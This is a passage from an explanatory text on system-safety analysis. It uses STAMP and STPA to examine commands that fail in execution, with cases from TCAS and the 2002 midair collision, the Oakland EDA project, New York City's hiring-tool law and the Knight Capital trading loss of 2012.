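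STPA does more to prompt the analyst, because it requires a process model for each controller. Writing down what TCAS assumes about the aircraft can lead the analyst to ask how fast the aircraft can climb. But an analyst who does not know that climb performance falls with altitude could still miss the problem with either method.

Leveson's own comparison favored STPA, but it is limited evidence. Leveson compared an STPA of TCAS with a fault tree by the research organization MITRE. A fault tree is a diagram that works backward from an accident to its possible causes. MITRE's had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, and Leveson considered it the best available for a complex system that relied on software. STPA found more causes, partly because MITRE ended some branches when they reached a question of human factors. Leveson had no access to incident data that could show whether the extra causes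 mattered in practice. The tree also lacked the factors behind a 2002 midair collision, but Leveson concedes that STPA had the benefit of hindsight there.

FMEA has an advantage when engineers need to know how often something will go wrong. Sulaman and colleagues scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplied the scores to rank the risks. If an engineer has good records of how often a valve sticks, such a ranking can help them decide whether to pay for a second valve. According to VDA, reliable failure probabilities do not exist for software.

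## When the actuator makes its own decisions

On most airliners, the collision warning system TCAS cannot move the aircraft. It calculates the distance to another aircraft from the round-trip time of a radio message, combines this with altimeter readings, and advises the pilot. The pilot is its main actuator and, as Leveson writes, "may or may not respond".

Unlike a valve, a pilot can have reasons for not carrying out a command. Pilots have goals besides avoiding one particular collision, such as keeping clear of the ground and other aircraft. They have procedures for conflicting instructions, and they build a picture of the traffic from radio calls, a display and the view outside. In STAMP's terms, the pilot is also a controller, and the aircraft is the controlled process. A ferry's crew, an agency enforcing a law and an AI agent performing a task are also controllers. When one of them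 doesn't carry out a command, an investigator has to ask what it was told, what it believed and what else it was trying to do.

### One crew with two instructions

On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same altitude over southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS told its crew to descend. Both crews descended and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

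The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Each maneuver is safe only if the other crew also follows its TCAS instruction. Leveson notes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller.

What kind of failure this was again depends on whose command the analyst follows.

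| Command | What the Russian crew did | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS: climb | Descended | Inadequate execution |
| Air traffic controller: descend | Descended | Correct execution of an unsafe command |
| Both, considered together | Chose between them | Poor coordination between controllers |

Leveson chooses the last classification, which fits the later repairs. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with air traffic control. The designers also stopped assuming that pilots would follow every instruction, so a later version of the software checks whether the aircraft are moving as advised and can reverse its advice if one crew is not complying.

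### Does the category collapse?

If an actuator can be a controller, "inadequate execution" might just mean a bad decision by a lower-level controller. The Russian crew decided to descend, and the loading officer on the Herald of Free Enterprise decided to leave for the bridge before the doors were shut. Even a valve may be stuck because somebody decided not to service it. An investigator who keeps looking will find a decision behind almost any failed command, leaving almost nothing to classify as inadequate execution.

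A few cases don't fit this pattern. The Herald's assistant bosun was asleep and made no decision, and nobody at Tenerife decided to make the radio whistle. But these cases don't justify keeping the category, because the investigator can still ask who drew up the work schedule or chose the radios.

The category is better understood as describing how a command relates to its effect for one particular controller. If a pilot decides not to follow a TCAS order to climb, the event counts as inadequate execution for TCAS, even though it is also the pilot's own control decision. The category is still useful to TCAS's designers. They cannot make the pilot's decisions, so they have to plan for an order to climb that does not produce a climb, whatever the pilot's reasons.

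The category also determines what the higher controller needs to verify. With a valve, designers only need to know whether the signal arrived, whether the valve moved and how fast. With a pilot, they also need to know whether the pilot understood the advice, could fly it, had heard a conflicting instruction, and had any reason to prefer that one. Designers can check the valve with a position sensor, but to understand the pilot's reasons they need training records, interviews and rules about which instruction comes first.

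A drawback of this reply is that analysts can classify the same event differently. Suppose a legislature passes a safety law, an agency turns it into a regulation, a company turns that into a work instruction, and an operator ignores the instruction. An analyst who draws all four controllers will count three failures of execution (the law, the regulation and the instruction) and one wrong decision. An analyst who draws only the company and the operator will count one of each. Failures of execution make up 75 percent of the total in the first diagram and 50 percent in the second. Tallies from different accidents are therefore hard to compare unless the analysts drew the same levels.

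People at the top, such as a board of directors, can also use this category as an excuse by calling any accident a failure of execution by their staff. From their position, this will usually be true. Analysts can guard against this by asking at each level whether the people below could have carried out the command. On the Herald, for example, the loading officer sometimes had orders to be in two places at once.

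### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Three decades before STAMP, political scientists were studying orders that were not carried out. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky followed a project of the US Economic Development Administration in Oakland, California. As O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*, federal money would pay for an aircraft hangar and terminal, and a company would then lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local officials seemed to be in favor, and there was little open conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened.

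Pressman and Wildavsky found no villain. The causes, in their words, were "of a prosaic and everyday character": many people had to give their approval, and then had to keep to what they had agreed. They counted 70 agreements that the project needed. If each has the same probability p and none affects the others, the probability of getting them all is

p⁷⁰

If each of the 70 agreements has a 99 percent chance of success, all 70 succeed about 49 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, all 70 succeed about 3 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of completing the whole chain, each agreement would need about a 99.85 percent chance. A plan that everybody supports can therefore still be unlikely to happen, and this makes it hard to explain why any government program succeeds.

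Bowen (1982) replied that the puzzle comes partly from the choice of formula. People who are refused can ask again. They can also bundle several approvals into one, use each agreement to make the next more likely, or shrink the project so that it needs fewer approvals. The table applies these tactics to the Oakland chain, using invented odds.

| Tactic | Assumption | Chance of getting every agreement |
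|---|---|---|
| None | 70 agreements at 95% | 3% |
| Ask again after a refusal | The second request also has a 95% chance | 84% |
| Bundle approvals | 10 packages at 95% | 60% |
| Build momentum | The first 10 agreements at 95%, the other 60 at 99.9% | 56% |
| Cut the project down | 20 agreements at 95% | 36% |

Repeating the request helps the most, but the 84 percent figure is too high because an official who refused for a reason will probably still have that reason next month. If the second request has only an even chance of success, the figure falls to 17 percent. The sender also has to learn that the first request failed while there is still time to make another. An agency can wait a month for an answer, but TCAS has less than a minute.

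Bowen shows that links between decisions can help, whereas the links between checks that Leveson describes do harm. On the Herald, either of two men could have made sure that the doors were closed, so their tendency to fail together increased the risk. In Oakland every agreement was necessary, so the project would have had a better chance if the agreements had tended to succeed together. In the extreme case, one sympathetic official's approval settles everything, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds is 95 percent instead of 3, but an unsympathetic official in the same position can stop the whole project.

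Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the range of probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how policies are carried out. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story afterward, and that they overlooked earlier studies when they claimed to be starting a new field. The arithmetic still shows that a long chain of likely steps can be unlikely to succeed as a whole, but it can't predict how often real orders fail, because the percentages are not measurements.

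### Orders that change on the way down

In the Oakland formula, each person either agrees to an order or doesn't. But an order can also be accepted at every level and still change along the way. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how this happens among teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. They have more cases than they have time for, and no rulebook covers every situation, so they develop routines for deciding whom to see first and which violations to let go. In practice, these routines become the policy, even when they differ from what the legislature wrote.

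In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen made a similar argument about accidents. In a passage Leveson quotes, he writes that "the normal efforts of many actors", all under pressure to produce more for less, probably create the conditions for an accident over time. An ordinary variation in somebody's behavior then triggers it. Leveson's example is the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Under financial and political pressure, managers had shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff, but nobody had decided at any one point to run a dangerous plant. The plant had already had a warning the year before, when a similar leak did far less harm.

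Local adaptation can help when orders are wrong or incomplete. At the English chemical reactor, an operator could have prevented the release by breaking the rule to leave the controls alone and turning up the cooling water. Orders also leave out much that their writers take for granted. When employees in a dispute "work to rule", doing exactly what their instructions require and no more, work often slows drastically.

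Pilots can be right to depart from a TCAS instruction too. TCAS relies on measured altitude, which can be wrong, and a pilot who can clearly see the other aircraft may know better. But a pilot can also be looking at the wrong aircraft, as the helicopter crew near Washington probably were, and cannot see the instruction the other crew has received. Adapting an order is safest when the person doing it can see the effects, as when a nurse adjusts the care of a patient in the room, and is much more dangerous when the order is coordinated with an order to someone else.

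Rasmussen also distinguished between two styles of control, which Leveson takes up in the 2011 book. A higher level can prescribe each action, or it can set an objective and leave the method to the people below. If it prescribes the action, any departure counts as a failure of execution until somebody shows otherwise. If it sets an objective, it expects the method to change and has to check whether the result was achieved. The higher level needs to hear about changes in both cases. If an operator reports that a rule doesn't work, managers can correct it for everyone, but an unreported workaround protects only that operator's shift, and managers still believe the rule is sound.

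### New York City's law on hiring tools

In late 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law makes a good test case because researchers have studied how employers responded, and state auditors have examined what the enforcing agency did.

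The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires an employer with a low ratio to publish it.

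Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and only one of them be covered. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that judgment. The employer, which is the actuator here, can therefore decide that the command does not apply to it. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 leaves room for a similar judgment. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, it covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, and it requires notices but no bias audits.

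For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers, finding bias audits from 18 and notices from 13. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. These numbers are very low for such common software, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and they correspond to different faults in the control path.

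| Why the students might have found nothing | How it looks from the city's level |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | There was nothing to carry out |
| The employer does not know about the law | The command did not arrive |
| The employer has decided that its tool is not covered | The actuator made its own decision, rightly or wrongly |
| The employer is still looking for an auditor | Execution is late because an input is missing |
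| The employer has an audit but keeps it private | The actuator disobeyed |
| The employer notifies candidates by email or post | The notice was given where the students could not see it |
| The employer posted the documents somewhere obscure | The command was carried out badly |

Publicizing the law would help an employer that has never heard of it, but not one that is hiding a bad audit result. That employer may have calculated that risking the fine is cheaper than publishing the audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The published audit could supply evidence for a discrimination case, which can cost more.

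The enforcing agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, is both an actuator for the city's lawmakers and a controller of employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective".

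The agency had mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this channel by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. In June 2025, the commissioner at the time had told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The lack of complaints was weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that a tool assessed them, and many who did call may not have got through. The Herald's master had similarly assumed the doors were shut because he heard nothing about them.

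The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The difference is good evidence that the agency's check was weak. The agency's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help in judging possible violations. Some companies may account for several of the 17 problems, so the count does not mean that half of the companies broke the law. All 32 had also published something, so they are a poor guide to employers that published nothing.

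Mayuga's testimony could illustrate Lipsky's book. The agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, the mayor's office had provided no new resources, and the agency took an "education-first approach". It was largely explaining a law it had been ordered to enforce. This was not unreasonable at first, when the rules were new and employers had trouble telling whether they were covered. But the agency had no reliable way to know whether the explanations were working.

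At the lawmakers' level this was a failure of execution, but at the agency's level it was a decision to rely on complaints. The law was also partly to blame because it left employers so much room to decide whether it applied to them, and the missing resources are what Leveson would call a missing input. Treating the whole episode as failed execution spares the lawmakers criticism, and treating it as a badly written law spares the agency criticism for misrouted telephone calls, which it could have worked to fix without any new law.

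*Null Compliance* says that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found proactive enforcement was allowed and rarely used. If the Comptroller is right, the agency chose to wait for complaints.

The agency accepted ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more use of the technology office. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The accepted changes should help people who already know they have something to complain about, but the agency still won't have tested its belief that few other people are affected by violations.

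That may change under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money, more staff and a new research division. It also reports that algorithmic decision-making is one of the agency's priorities. More staff can read the published audits more carefully, but to learn about employers that have published nothing, they would have to ask which tools those employers use and how much they rely on the output.

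## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading router that did not do what its owners assumed

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm in Jersey City, New Jersey, lost more than $460 million because new software had not reached one of its eight order-routing servers. Customers had sent in 212 small orders, and the router responded by sending out millions of orders over about 45 minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, investigated the loss. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is the fullest official account. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. At the time of the loss, Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, and this router handled at least 1 percent of all such trading.

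### How the router knew when to stop

The router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform. For each one, it sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available there.

Suppose a parent order is for 1,000 shares and the router buys 100 at a time. After each purchase it has to work out how many are left:

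remaining shares = shares in the parent order − shares already bought

After ten purchases, the calculated number of shares left to buy is zero and the router stops. If the code that sends the child orders never receives the count of shares bought, that number stays at 1,000 and the router keeps buying.

SMARS had an old function called Power Peg, which relied on such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to an earlier point in the router's sequence, to use it for something else, and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg no longer received the count. This had no effect for seven years because nothing called the function.

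*The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account that draws on people who worked at the firm, adds that Power Peg's tests began to fail during the 2005 changes, and that engineers deleted them because nobody used the function any more. If so, Knight discarded a warning that the function was broken.

### One flag with two meanings

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered individual investors better prices, on August 1, 2012. The SEC had approved it only on July 3. According to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012), the exchange had already made 35 changes to its trading rules that year, and firms had to keep updating their systems to comply.

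Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could handle orders for the program. Each order carried flags, which were yes-or-no settings, and the engineers marked the new orders with a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. *The Knight Capital Disaster* explains that the order format had no room for another flag. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, so the flag would have only its new meaning once every server received the update.

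Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to the eighth server, and nobody checked. Installing in stages usually limits the harm from a bad update because problems appear on a few machines first. Here it could not expose the omission, because customers' orders for the program would not arrive until August 1. *The Knight Capital Disaster* mentions a successful trial on one live server, but that server had the new code.

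According to the same account, the missed server was down for maintenance, and the installation script skipped it and reported success. These details are uncertain, partly because the account gives ten servers where the SEC gives eight. If the account is right about the script, Knight's staff had the same kind of misleading indicator as the operators at Three Mile Island.

The table shows how the same instruction came to have different effects.

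| Period | Orders with the flag | The seven updated servers | The eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | None | Power Peg is present but idle | Power Peg is present but idle |
| August 1, from the opening | Arriving | The new code fills each order correctly | Power Peg runs and does not stop |
| After staff remove the new code | Still arriving | Power Peg runs and does not stop | Power Peg runs and does not stop |

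### Forty-five minutes of trading

The first signs were 97 automated emails that Knight's systems sent to staff before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m. The emails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders for the new program, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who did might have found the wording reassuring, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

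After trading opened at 9:30, the router made over 4 million executions (completed trades) for the 212 parent orders, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order, at an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but SMARS did not receive this information.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have and would need to buy back. Its trading had also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. When Knight undid the positions, it had to sell shares for less than it had paid.

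Few of the trades could be undone. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software* reports that the exchange canceled trades only where the price was at least 30 percent away from its level at the start of trading, which applied to six of the 140 securities it reviewed. The first estimate of the loss was $440 million, or about $10 million a minute by Popper's (2012) calculation in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital (2012) put the loss at $461.1 million, including related costs. Within a week, outside investors had put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company.

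### Removing the software that worked

While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still had Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, so Power Peg started to run there too. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share going to Power Peg rose from one eighth to all of them. The SEC's order does not give the time of this step, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss the step caused.

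Reverting to the old code was reasonable, because the trouble had started on the first day of a new program and the new code seemed the obvious cause. The web engineer John Allspaw points out in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that going back to the last working version is a common response to a problem with new software. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the engineers believed they were restoring a version they knew to be good.

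In STAMP's terms, the staff had a wrong process model of their actuator. The old software was safe only as long as no order carried the flag, but they thought it was safe because it had run for years without trouble. The seven servers correctly executed the command to remove the new code, but the command was wrong because it restored the old software while orders still carried the flag.

Knight's mistaken model persisted after the emergency. In an August 9 filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems After August 1* (2012), Knight still linked the problem to software installed "that day" and said it had since removed that software.

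Restoring the old version would have been risky even if all eight servers had received the new code. If the new code had contained a minor bug and staff had gone back to the old version while flagged orders were still coming in, Power Peg would have started on all eight. Engineers who want to reverse an update therefore need to know what else has changed since the old version last ran. When they can't find out in time, an action that works whatever the cause is safer. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whichever version was at fault.

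### Where the time went

A trading loss grows by the minute, so there is no single deadline for stopping it, but a useful one is the point at which the firm can no longer absorb the loss. Knight Capital had $364.8 million in cash at the end of June 2012. At the average rate of loss, that would have lasted about 36 minutes. This figure is rough because Knight had other assets and learned the full loss only when it sold the shares.

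Detection took little of the 45 minutes. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, and exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Disconnecting should also have been quick. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012) cites a former high-speed trader who said that even a minute or two would have been surprising. That leaves roughly 40 minutes for the decision to disconnect.

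Staff seem to have spent most of the delay looking for the cause. The unwanted shares collected in the 33 Account, a holding account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares had come from. Their monitoring screen fell behind in heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures. It did not sound an alarm or show the limits, so the person watching had to know each limit by heart. Bloomberg News reports that staff went through eight sets of software before they found the fault.

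Knight's staff could have stopped the trading without finding the fault, but the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would also have interrupted service to customers, which probably made the decision harder without a diagnosis. The sources differ on who finally stopped the trading. The Wall Street Journal reports that the exchange decided to shut Knight off after several calls, while *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes a decision at Knight.

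Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, interpret such events using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory. It holds that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that people have too little time to intervene. Knight fits the first condition well, since few people would have connected a disused function with a new program for small investors. It fits the second only partly, because although nobody could have stopped the first few thousand trades by hand, people had emails arriving over the hour and a half before the opening, and about 40 minutes after the first telephone call.

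If Knight had stopped at 9:35, it would have lost about $50 million at the average rate, and probably less, because the errant trading was still building up. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that total volume on the exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it in the third, and peaked at six times the average at 9:58.

### An actuator or a controller?

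Several commands were in play that morning, and they failed in different ways.

| Command | Who or what had to carry it out | Result | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the new code on eight servers | The technician | Seven received it | Inadequate execution |
| Fill this customer's order | SMARS | The eighth server did not stop when the order was full | Inadequate execution |
| Buy or sell these shares (a child order) | The exchanges | Carried out correctly | Wrong decision by SMARS |
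| Remove the new code from seven servers | The technology staff | Carried out correctly | Wrong decision by the staff |

The second and third rows describe the same behavior. SMARS served as an actuator for the trading platform and carried out a correct order wrongly. It was also a controller that decided when to buy and sell on the exchanges, and it did so with a bad algorithm and without the feedback it needed. Leveson classifies these flaws separately, but the router had both.

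The bad algorithm explains why the eighth server did not stop, but only the failed installation explains why the same customer orders did harm there and not on the other seven. An investigator who treated SMARS only as a badly programmed controller could fix Power Peg's count and still leave Knight with no way of knowing what its servers were running. If the investigator examined only the installation, they could miss that nothing in Knight's systems would have stopped a router that went wrong for some other reason.

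Two months after the loss, Leveson told an SEC roundtable on market technology in Washington that in many such accidents "each individual component worked exactly the way it was expected to work", and the surprise was in how the components interacted. The Kitchen Soap essay applies this remark to Knight. It fits the exchanges, the seven updated servers and the hardware, but it fits the eighth server less well, since that server did not have the software its owners expected and Power Peg had been broken since 2005.

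### Defenses that need different amounts of foresight

The SEC names several measures that could have prevented or reduced the loss. They differ in how much Knight would have had to foresee.

| Defense | When it would have acted | What Knight had to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Power Peg | 2003 | Something might call the old code again |
| Retest Power Peg after moving the count | 2005 | Moving the count might break a disused function |
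| Check the software on every server | July 2012 | An installation might miss a server |
| Compare outgoing orders with incoming ones | Within seconds of the opening | The router might send too many orders |
| Stop trading automatically at a limit | Within seconds of the opening | Something might go wrong |

Deleting the code is the most reliable of these, because a server can't run a function it doesn't have. But deletion takes work, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes Power Peg as deeply entangled with other parts of the router. A new flag might also have kept the eighth server from starting Power Peg, although the SEC does not list it among the measures that could have averted the loss.

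The SEC suggests that a second technician could have noticed the missed server, but a technician who read the same "success" message would have missed it too. A better check would confirm which version each server is running and keep any server with the wrong version out of the market. The same check would suit AI services whose configurations differ between servers.

Knight checked orders for errors mainly before they reached SMARS. The router had a price limit, but it did not apply to orders like these 212, which were received before the opening and intended for the opening auction. Knight had no check at the router's exit to ensure that the shares bought for a parent order never exceeded the number the customer asked for. A separate program would have to count the shares, because the router's own count had broken.

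An automatic cutoff needs the least foresight. The 33 Account already had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they passed $2 million in less than a second. If the final loss was about 7 percent of the positions, a cutoff at the limit would have cost Knight about $140,000, plus any losses on orders already sent. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

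A cutoff can also stop a firm that is working properly, which may be especially harmful in a falling market. Min and Borch argue that under some conditions, practices that make one firm more reliable can make the whole market less stable. During the flash crash of May 2010, many firms quickly stopped trading, which left fewer buyers and made the fall worse. The case for a cutoff at Knight is still strong, because a limit on the gap between customers' orders and the router's trades would not trip just because prices were falling.

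The Kitchen Soap essay objects to the whole list. Steps that would have prevented an accident are easy to name afterward, but naming them doesn't explain why capable people thought they had done enough. The SEC's order, for example, does not explain why the technician believed that all the servers had the new code. If a script wrongly reported success, as *The Knight Capital Disaster* claims, other firms would need to know that so they could check their own scripts for the same fault. The objection is strongest against the first three defenses, which address this particular chain of events. It is weaker against the last two, which would have worked even if nobody had thought of Power Peg, and which the SEC had required before the accident.

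### A rule that Knight believed it had followed

In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, which required firms that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that blocked erroneous orders and orders exceeding a preset limit on the firm's capital. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its systems before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, which could not reveal that one was missing. In March 2012 the chief executive, who believed that the controls met the rule, signed the annual certificate. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

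Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

The settlement in October 2013 was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC's press release (2013). Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 3 percent of what the accident had cost it. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, controlled its routers and responded to incidents, and whether its capital limits automatically blocked orders before they went out.

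The SEC required the consultant to certify that Knight had carried out the recommendations. The consultant then had to return within 180 days to report on whether the new controls were reasonably designed and how the firm was enforcing them.

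## How hazard analysis searches for commands that fail, 2018 to 2026

Investigators of an accident such as Knight Capital's can work backward from the loss. Analysts who want to prevent an accident have no loss to start from. With STPA, they go through a system's commands one at a time and ask how each could lead to harm.

The method has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control structure, with its controllers, commands and feedback. In the third step, they look for unsafe control actions. In the fourth, they look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might be executed badly or not at all.

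The third step covers only what controllers do. For the aircraft's braking computer, Leveson and Thomas identify six unsafe commands and turn each into a rule. One rule is that the computer must send the brake command within a set time after touchdown. None of the rules applies to the wiring, the hydraulics or the brakes, so the second question needs a separate search. Analysts usually add actuators and sensors to the diagram only in the fourth step.

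### Ten ways a brake command can go wrong

Leveson and Thomas follow the command from the computer to the wheels and ask what could happen at each stage. The table lists their ten cases. Most of the braking examples are theirs, but those in italics are invented.

| Part of the loop | What happens | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Control path | The actuator does not receive the command | There is a wiring error |
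| Control path | The actuator receives it but does not respond | The actuator has failed |
| Control path | The actuator responds, but the process feels no effect | *The rod between the actuator and the brake has snapped* |
| Control path | The command arrives distorted | *A command for full braking arrives as one for light braking* |
| Control path | The actuator responds badly | It responds too slowly, so there is too little braking |
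| Control path | The process feels the wrong effect | *Only the left wheels get any braking force* |
| Control path | The actuator acts although nobody sent a command | A faulty hydraulic valve applies the brakes during take-off |
| Controlled process | The process receives the command but does not respond | The hydraulic pressure is too low |
| Controlled process | The process responds wrongly | The wheels slide on a wet runway |
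| Controlled process | The process acts as if it had received a command | *A jammed brake drags during take-off* |

Some causes lie in an earlier command. In one of the handbook's scenarios, somebody has already switched the wheel brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses the computer. The computer then sends a correct brake command and the brakes do not respond, although every part is working. An analyst who looked only for broken parts between the computer and the wheels would miss this cause.

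Leveson and Thomas cover security as well as safety by also asking whether an attacker could cause each case. An attacker might flood the system so that the brake command can't get through, or inject the command that switches the brakes to the alternate mode. The aircraft behaves the same way whether an attacker or a forgetful pilot changed the mode, but the remedies differ. A warning light would help the pilot remember, while stopping the attacker requires checking who sent the command.

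Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in analyzing causes is to list single factors, such as "loss of power", without explaining how they combine to produce a hazard. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives beginners unfinished sentences to complete for their own system, such as "Cmd received but ignored because…".

A 2012 accident in the handbook shows why the combinations matter. A Tupolev airliner made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and quickly raised engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. A list might have included "reversers do not deploy", but the worst of the danger came from the pilots raising engine power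 because they believed the reversers had deployed.

In the other accident, aircraft batteries malfunctioned in 2013. An environmental control system was supposed to clear the smoke by moving valves, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system. The fault that made the command necessary also prevented the valves from carrying it out. Separate entries for "battery malfunction" and "valves lose power" would not have shown that the two would happen together.

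An actuator can also do something other than what the controller ordered. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at another aircraft in a planned test. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one was poorly positioned. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

### Assuming that the safe command was given

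The handbook's cases show analysts where to look, but beginners can still get stuck. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that the search for unsafe commands works well but the search for scenarios "feels ad-hoc". Thomas's newer method gives the search for scenarios, which is the fourth step, a fixed form too.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) starts from an unsafe command and sorts its possible explanations into four classes. In the first, the controller has correct information and still gives the unsafe command. In the second, the controller gives it because the feedback is wrong or missing. The other two classes cover the control path and the controlled process. For these, the analyst assumes instead that the controller acted safely and asks how the process could still behave as if it had not.

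Suppose the unsafe control action is that the computer does not send the brake command during landing. The analyst assumes that the computer does send it, then looks for ways the aircraft could still fail to brake. The table shows this reasoning for all four types of unsafe control action.

| Unsafe control action | Control-path class | Process class |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: the computer sends no brake command on landing | The computer sends it, but the brakes do not receive it | The brakes receive it but do not respond |
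| Unwanted: the computer sends a brake command during take-off | The computer sends nothing, but the brakes receive a command | The brakes receive nothing but engage anyway |
| Mistimed: the computer sends the brake command too late | The computer sends it on time, but it arrives late | It arrives on time, but the brakes respond late |
| Wrong duration: the computer stops braking too soon | The computer commands braking for long enough, but the brakes receive the command too briefly | The brakes receive it for long enough but release too soon |

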